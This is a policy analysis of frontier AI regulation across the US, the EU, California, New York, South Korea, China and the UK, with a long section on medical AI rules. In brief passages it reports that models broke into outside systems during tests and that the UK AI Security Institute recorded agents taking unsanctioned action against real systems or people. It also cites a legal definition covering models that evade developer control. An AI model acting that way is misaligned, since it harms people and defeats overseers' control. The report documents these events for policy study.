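OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a government directive. It had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but that day it launched only a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company was acting at the government's request.

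OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access for its users, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration cleared the broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

### Is this licensing?

Conner's article in Lawfare calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument more fully in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works on technology policy. On Conner's account, the administration now acts as a licensing authority for frontier models, deciding what standard they must meet, who may have them early and when they may go on sale, though no statute gives it that power. The system developed through several steps. The export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what could happen to them,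 and OpenAI's "voluntary" agreement two weeks later has to be understood in that light.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects to unchecked power used in secret. An administration could, for example, name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The James Madison Institute similarly worries that when the government can block a company's revenue, it can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including concessions about what a model may say.

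Conner's charge is also made outside the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a de facto licensing regime on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and the Cato Institute wrote in July of a "licensing system in disguise".

The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. It wrote the clause against licensing into the order, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, presents the order as a measure to support innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Trump's comments on the Accord are consistent with this position. A defender could add that the June directive restricted foreign access on national security grounds, which is the purpose of export controls, and that OpenAI was free to say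 no.

That defence is accurate about the legal form but much weaker on the practical effect, because a directive that covers every foreigner in the United States also ends access for Americans. OpenAI's freedom to refuse also meant less in practice than it would have a month earlier.

Still, Conner's evidence consists mainly of two episodes in one month, both before the companies agreed to the framework. Neither shows what would happen now to a developer that released a covered model without offering the government early access. If the government left such a release alone, "voluntary" would be a fair description. The June episodes did show that the government can stop or reverse a release when it chooses to. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested on 16 June that the Anthropic episode might preview how the order would work, and the limits on GPT-5.6 ten days later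 made that more plausible.

The term "licensing" is in one respect too generous, because an applicant for a licence normally knows the criteria, the deadline and where to appeal, and Anthropic had none of these. Transformer called the outcome the "worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already in use.

### What a company could challenge in court

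An openly mandatory licensing scheme would be easier to challenge in court than the methods the administration has used so far. Just Security, a site on national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully create such a scheme without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

| Route | Can the developer refuse? | What could it take to court? |
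|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing and the framework under Order 14409 | Yes | Very little, as long as taking part is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Yes | Nothing, because the Accord imposes no legal duty |
| Informal request to delay or limit a release | Yes, in law | A claim of coercion, if it can prove that the request was really a threat |
| Export control directive | No | Claims that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |

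Developers that join the framework can't enforce the order against the government either, because Section 5 states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, or were careless with its technical secrets, the developer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

An export control directive is a legal command, and wilfully disobeying one can be a crime. Courts can review it, but less fully than most agency decisions. The Commerce Department usually bases its export controls on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary or unexplained agency decisions. If the June directive rested on the 2018 Act, a court was least able to consider Anthropic's best complaints, which were that the evidence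 was thin and the letter gave no reasons.

Anthropic could still have argued that the directive went beyond the statute. A model used over the internet stays on the company's servers, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Anthropic could also have argued that the directive restricted speech, though Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) count as speech under the First Amendment. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security.

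Anthropic has been willing to sue this administration. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the dispute went to two federal courts, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. But few lawsuits finish within 19 days, and a company that expects to get its model back soon has good reason to negotiate instead.

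A company in OpenAI's position has even weaker grounds for a legal challenge, because there was no order for a judge to set aside. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech they dislike, but to rely on that ruling OpenAI would have had to show both that the government threatened it and that releasing a model is speech. Its public statement that limiting the launch was the best way forward would not have helped its case.

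All of this assumes the model runs on its developer's servers. The government can't recall a model whose weights are already public, because anyone may have a copy. It would have to act before publication. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating such models.

### What companies lose without published rules

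Order 14409 sets no computing-power threshold like the EU's or California's, so a developer has to wait for the NSA to run tests it can't see in advance. The developer can't design a model to meet a standard it hasn't read, or tell investors with much confidence when the model will go on sale. Smaller developers that were not at the August meeting know even less. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based." Khan attributed this to officials who had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts needed to assess them.

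The uncertainty also affects organisations that use the models. If a hospital's triage tool had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June unless its maker had another model ready. The maker would also have had to check that the replacement performed as well on the same patients. The hospital would have had no warning, and nobody could have told it how long the outage would last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, adds that companies may need to consider whether they can check the nationality of the people who use their AI systems. Many hospitals and banks employ foreign nationals, so a narrower version of the June directive could bar some staff from a tool their colleagues could still use.

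There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy and discretion. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry it most. Acting case by case is also much faster than passing a law, which matters when a new model may do things its predecessor could not. These arguments support keeping the tests secret, but they hardly apply to the procedure. The government could publish who decides, on what evidence, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal, without revealing the tests. Bank supervisors already publish the handbooks their examiners use while keeping each bank's rating confidential.

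## Which other places bind frontier developers by law?

The US executive branch relies mostly on requests, but California has bound frontier developers by statute since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. In South Korea, a national law imposes safety duties for the most powerful systems. China requires many AI services to go through a security assessment before the public can use them. The UK government tests frontier models only when their developers agree.

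### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue, including the revenue of affiliated companies.

The law covers only what it calls catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the text, this means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An agent that shut down a power grid on its own could meet this definition, but a diagnostic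 model that missed tumours in thousands of patients would not, because the definition doesn't include misdiagnosis.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

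Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report mostly covers basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

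The law does not prescribe a test, a pass mark or an outside evaluator. A report could state that no outsider was involved and still comply. But a large developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, so the law goes somewhat further than requiring disclosure. The weakness is that each company writes its own promises and can loosen them later if it publicly explains why.

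California's legislature considered stronger rules than those in SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047 (Park, 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators dropped the audits and raised the threshold to address opponents' concerns.

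Without audits, employees may be the best source of evidence that a company has broken its promises. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee sues over a dismissal, for example, and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

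This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole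 text with one modelled on California's law.

The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not ban unsafe deployment. It copies the computing and revenue thresholds of California's SB 53, the ten subjects the framework must cover and the contents of the transparency report almost word for word. Like SB 53, it requires developers to disclose how they test and to keep their own promises, but it doesn't require any particular test. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53 and a higher maximum fine for repeat violations, but it has no whistleblower section.

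New York's main addition is a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act. The department also supervises the state's banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement names the company's owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years.

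This resembles a registration scheme more than a licence, because the Act doesn't let the office reject a filing on the ground that a model is unsafe. But the office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably use that power to demand more information about a company's tests, but ordering a test that the Act doesn't mention would invite a legal challenge.

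### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, the main steps were for the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with federal policy, and officials to draft a uniform law for Congress.

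The order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes either an act of Congress to pre-empt the law (override it with federal law) or a court ruling that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. Such a challenge would be difficult because there is no federal frontier AI statute for the state laws to conflict with. The government would probably have to argue that they burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. Lathrop GPM advised its clients in June that state laws remained enforceable until a court ruled or Congress acted.

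Congress has tried several times. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill before passing it. By September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. Three proposals matter most for frontier developers:

- On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It ran into Democratic opposition in the House within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year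 preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model under this bill only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that outside evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

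None of these had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

Overriding the state laws wouldn't necessarily weaken the rules, because a federal requirement for audits twice a year, or a federal power to block releases, would go well beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The risk for supporters of those laws is that Congress keeps the override but drops the audits, as California's legislators dropped their own audit requirement.

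### South Korea's rules for the most powerful systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

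To fall under Article 32, a system must pass the computing threshold, and the decree adds that it must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria when the law took effect. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, cites estimates that GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had already passed the computing threshold, so the government must have been relying on the other two criteria. That position is much harder to defend since several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests over the summer.

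The ministry's guidelines contain the most specific instructions, but Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that they rank below the Act, the decree and the ministry's notices and aren't binding. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* reports that, under the guidelines, a frontier developer should look for risks by studying research, past incidents and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams should assess those risks, and the developer should update the assessment every quarter. After taking steps to reduce a risk, the developer should repeat the assessment to see whether they worked.

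Enforcement is also light for now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government note for exporters, describes a grace period of at least a year during which the ministry will generally not investigate or fine companies unless there is serious harm, such as loss of life.

### "High-impact" AI in South Korea

The Act has separate duties for "high-impact" AI, however much computing power went into it. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the uses that can qualify, including energy supply, drinking water, healthcare services, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and loan assessments. Companies that supply such systems need a risk management plan, an explanation of how the system reaches its results, measures to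 protect users, human oversight and records of all this.

The list closely resembles the EU's high-risk categories, but the ministry interprets it far more narrowly. A system on the list counts as high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Under the guidelines, a system usually doesn't meet this second condition if a person with proper authority genuinely reviews its output and makes the final decision. A Korean bank could therefore keep its credit-scoring tool out of the category by having a loan officer decide each case rather than simply approve whatever the tool recommends. In the EU, the same tool would remain high-risk. When the law took effect, the Korean government said no domestic service qualified as high-impact.

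Park's more basic objection is that the ministry protects the wrong people. Its guidelines treat a hospital or railway company that uses AI in its own work as a "user". The AI company must protect the hospital, but the hospital has no duties under this part of the Act and its patients are mostly not covered. The EU instead treats the hospital as a deployer with duties that protect patients. Park thinks a court could reject the ministry's reading, since guidelines don't bind judges. A presidential council has already called for the Act to be amended.

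### Does South Korea require developers to test their models?

Schwab and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their mapping study that, outside the EU, none of its twenty jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in the section on evaluation, they list two binding provisions that reach the company that built the model, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of the Korean Act. They also count South Korea's binding duties on developers in the section on risk assessment.

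The Korean text mostly supports the abstract. Under Article 30, companies that provide high-impact AI need only "endeavour" to obtain verification and certification in advance. Article 32 is binding and requires developers to assess risks, but it doesn't specify that they must test the model. A thorough assessment of a frontier system would be hard to do without testing, and the ministry could reasonably reject one that relied on paperwork alone. Still, the explicit reference to red-teaming appears in the guidelines. South Korea's binding duty to assess risk therefore probably requires some testing in practice, whereas the EU expressly requires adversarial tests.

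Other countries may follow the EU more closely. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require evaluation, but none had passed when the study closed on 30 July 2026.

### China's assessment before public release

China regulates particular kinds of AI service and has no computing threshold. Chatbots and similar products fall mainly under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, interprets this broadly, so in practice a company completes the filing before offering a general-purpose chatbot to the Chinese public.

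China's assessment has set pass marks, whereas the EU's Code of Practice leaves these to developers. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, the provider must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

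These tests mainly check the content of a model's answers. Most of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concern political speech, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of personal rights. Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in demanding uses such as medical information and critical infrastructure. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The question bank is also a poor test of an agent because it doesn't measure what a model does once it has access to a payment system.

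The Measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The filing system would not cover a bank's internal loan tool or a utility's control-room assistant, but it would probably cover a hospital's public chatbot.

China may eventually pass a broader law. Park thought China was unlikely to adopt the general AI law that a group of scholars proposed in 2024. But on 3 November 2026, according to the news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement does not itself add any duties for developers.

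### Testing by agreement in the UK

The UK has no statute on frontier models. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but two years later Schwab and colleagues found no binding UK duty to assess or test such models. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities, attacks their safeguards and measures how much they help a person do something harmful. It has no statutory mandate and tests only models that companies choose to submit.

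The institute's tests are substantial despite its lack of legal powers. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. But it can't make a developer change a model because of what it finds, or demand access to a model the developer doesn't want to share. A hospital or bank shouldn't treat the institute's testing of a model as official approval.

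### Thresholds, tests and legal force

| Jurisdiction | What brings a developer under the rules | Duty to test | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, including adversarial testing | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| US federal government | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | No; developers may offer early access | Voluntary, though export controls can bind |
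| California | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | No set test, but large developers must follow their own frameworks | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York | Same as California | Same as California | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and potentially broad impact | Risk assessment; only the guidelines mention red-teaming | Binding since January 2026, with most fines suspended for at least a year |
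| China | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Yes, mostly of content, before release | Binding, with test methods in technical standards |
| UK | None | No; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | No binding duty |

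## What must be shown before AI is used on patients?

The laws that bind frontier developers do little to establish whether a model is good at medicine. Medical device law does more, but it applies only to software that a company sells for a medical purpose. In the EU, an outside body reviews most diagnostic software before sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the review, often by comparing the product with one already on the market. Both systems developed around software that does one fixed job, and regulators are still working out what evidence they should require for a product built on a frontier model.

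### Why the same advice can be regulated or not

A product's legal status depends on its intended purpose, roughly what its maker offers it for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that the manufacturer intends for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Authorities judge that intention from the label, instructions and advertising. The US definition is similar. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes it as covering software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in its treatment or prevention.

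If a company sells an app that uses a frontier model to judge from a photograph whether a mole looks cancerous, the app is a medical device. A general chatbot running on the same model may give the same answer about the same photograph, but it probably isn't a device because its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not for diagnosis or treatment, although users could connect their medical records to it.

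A disclaimer doesn't always keep software outside FDA oversight. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can fall under it if the software's claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making.

Starting from intended purpose makes sense because a regulator needs a claim to check the product against, and without that limit search engines and textbooks might need clearance too. But the danger to a patient comes from what the software tells them, whatever its stated purpose. Device regulators may also do the least checking on the AI that patients consult most. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used large language models reported using one for mental health, yet the FDA has not authorised any AI device for mental health, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

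### How EU device law combines with the AI Act

The Medical Device Regulation sorts software into classes by the harm that a decision based on it could cause. For the three higher classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to check products.

| Class | Software that belongs there | Who checks before sale? | High-risk under the AI Act as a device? |
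|---|---|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm | Notified body | Yes |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious harm or lead to surgery | Notified body | Yes |
| IIa | Informs other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | Notified body | Yes |
| I | Most other medical software | The manufacturer | No |

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the evidence that the device is safe and works as claimed. This duty is binding, but the regulation gives manufacturers some choice over the type of evidence. EU guidance from 2020 divides the evaluation of software into three parts. For example, the maker of a tool that finds pneumonia on X-rays would show that the patterns it reports indicate pneumonia, that the software detects them accurately, and that the results are clinically useful for the intended patients.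 Existing data may be enough, but Class III devices normally need a study on people.

From August 2028, AI devices in the three higher classes must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including tests against thresholds that the manufacturer sets in advance. The 2026 amendment's narrower definition of a safety component won't exempt most makers of diagnostic software. As Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains, an AI system also counts as high-risk if it is itself the regulated product.

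The notified body checks the requirements of both device law and the AI Act in a single procedure. The manufacturer can also add the AI Act's quality-management duties to the system it already runs under device law, according to the recitals of the European Union's amending law. Under the same recitals, notified bodies that already assess devices may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties on devices begin. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act, and a shortage of designated bodies could delay products that are otherwise ready.

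The AI Act also lists some health uses separately in Annex III, whether or not the software is a medical device:

- sorting emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients
- deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for healthcare services
- assessing risk and setting prices for health and life insurance

Triage software can be both a listed use and a medical device. In that case the manufacturer follows the device procedure, but the recitals do not make clear which start date applies. The cautious assumption is December 2027, when the rules for listed uses begin.

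### Could medical devices leave the AI Act's main regime?

Device makers have argued that they shouldn't have to follow two overlapping laws, and the European Parliament partly agreed. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* describes an amendment, adopted by Parliament in March 2026, that would have moved the device rules from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Products in Section B follow their own sector's law, and the AI Act's requirements mostly apply to them only once the EU has written equivalents into that law.

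The final deal in May kept devices in Section A. Machinery received an exemption, while devices got only "a more limited mechanism", according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. This mechanism lets the Commission limit overlapping requirements. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, called this "not the outcome" it had sought.

The question is still open because on 16 December 2025 the Commission published a separate proposal to revise the device rules. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to Section B as one of the proposal's central reforms. The proposal would also relax the classification rule for software, so some products could drop into class I and avoid outside review.

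A single procedure would spare manufacturers duplicated paperwork, and notified bodies already understand clinical evidence better than a general AI authority would. But if devices moved to Section B before the EU had written AI requirements into device law, their makers would have no specific duties on training data, logging or human oversight in the meantime. The reclassification deserves at least as much attention because it would also remove the outside reviewer.

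### How the FDA clears software

US statute sorts devices into three classes by risk and provides three main routes to market:

- Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate.
- The De Novo route is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. Once the FDA has authorised it, later products can use it as theirs.
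- Premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk. The maker must provide scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including clinical trials.

A 510(k) application doesn't always need a clinical study. One example is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Steptoe reports that the app's maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Patients talk or type to the app. The language model handles the conversation, and a fixed algorithm works out the dose from a plan that the patient's doctor has set.

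FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc compares the product with an older insulin program called d-Nav. It marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company did submit software tests, a risk analysis and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The summary doesn't mention a language model.

The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. Nine months later, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of them generative. This is consistent with the clearance if the FDA regards UpDoc's dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data. That view is defensible, and it is sensible to keep the language model out of the dose calculation. But if the model records a blood sugar reading of 250 as 150, the patient may get the wrong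 instruction even though the calculator works correctly.

### The exemption for software that advises doctors

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some clinical decision support software out of the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses the statute's four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
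2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The conditions are set in law, but the FDA interprets them in guidance, which it revised on 6 January 2026, replacing a version from September 2022. The agency previously held that software offering one specific recommendation, rather than a range of options, failed the third condition. It now intends not to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

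Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the agency's revised guidance on clinical decision support software as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental shift toward deregulation, because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA had not asked for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

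The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet, because a model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A tool that retrieves passages from a guideline and shows them to the doctor has a fairly strong claim to the exemption. The claim is weaker if the tool answers from the model alone, since the doctor can read its reasons but has little to check them against. Even when the sources are good, a doctor with ten minutes per patient may not open them.

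Software for patients can't use this exemption, and CITI Program, a training organisation, says such software generally counts as a medical device. Many companies therefore sell to clinicians or avoid clinical functions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale avoid the areas the FDA regulates, for example by handling administrative work.

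### Planning for updates in advance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. Since December 2022, US statute has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how the maker will test them. The maker can then introduce those changes without applying again. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans date from 2020, before Congress authorised them. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan describe each change, set out a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its effects.

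UpDoc's plan covers new languages, newly approved insulins and readings from additional glucose monitors, but not replacing the language model. Every automated test must pass after each change, and data imported from another source must match manually entered data exactly. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan works because the company can specify the changes and knows the right output, both of which are much harder for open-ended conversation.

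### US rules on record systems and on care

Doctors also encounter AI in electronic record systems. The health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule applies to developers that want federal certification for these systems. Most hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, the developers have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply and give users information about it, including how they trained and validated it. The rule does not set a minimum level of accuracy. In December 2025, the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on them when making a purchase.

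State laws mostly govern how clinicians use AI. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a clinical message and how to reach a person. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Neither law requires anyone to test the software, and the Illinois ban applies however well a product performs.

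### The UK, South Korea and China

The UK still applies device regulations from 2002, which let manufacturers put much medical software in the lowest class and declare compliance themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to tighten these rules. In 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on the problems of real products, though taking part doesn't count as approval. The pilot included a tool from AutoMedica that uses a language model to answer questions from clinical guidelines, and one from Philips that drafts conclusions for radiology reports.

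In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a National Commission to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026. For now, hospitals have guidance from NHS England, which says a tool that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. American companies often sell similar tools as administrative software.

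South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued guidelines on approving generative AI medical devices in January 2025, the same month a binding law on digital medical products took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, but they help companies work out whether a product is a medical device and what evidence to submit. The FDA has not yet published draft guidance on the subject.

In China, rules on online consultations that the health authorities issued in 2022 forbid AI from replacing the doctor or generating prescriptions automatically, however well it performs in tests. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription. The rules do not stop doctors from using AI as an aid. Device regulation applies separately, and China generally puts AI that helps doctors make diagnostic or treatment decisions in its highest risk class if the algorithm is not yet well established in medicine.

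### How thoroughly have companies and hospitals tested medical AI?

The FDA can authorise an AI device without a published clinical study. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) examined 521 authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or about 43%. Only 22 devices had been through a randomised controlled trial. Some companies may have given the FDA data that they never published, so the 43% may include devices that were tested, but hospitals often can't examine the evidence for themselves.

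Research on language models has a different weakness, which is that few studies use data from real patient care. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024, and only 5% used such data. The most common task, in nearly 45% of the studies, was a test of medical knowledge such as answering licensing exam questions. Newer models would score higher than the ones in those studies, but higher exam scores don't make up for the missing patient data.

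Hospitals do not reliably test AI tools themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. These were mostly conventional models, which are easier to check than a chatbot.

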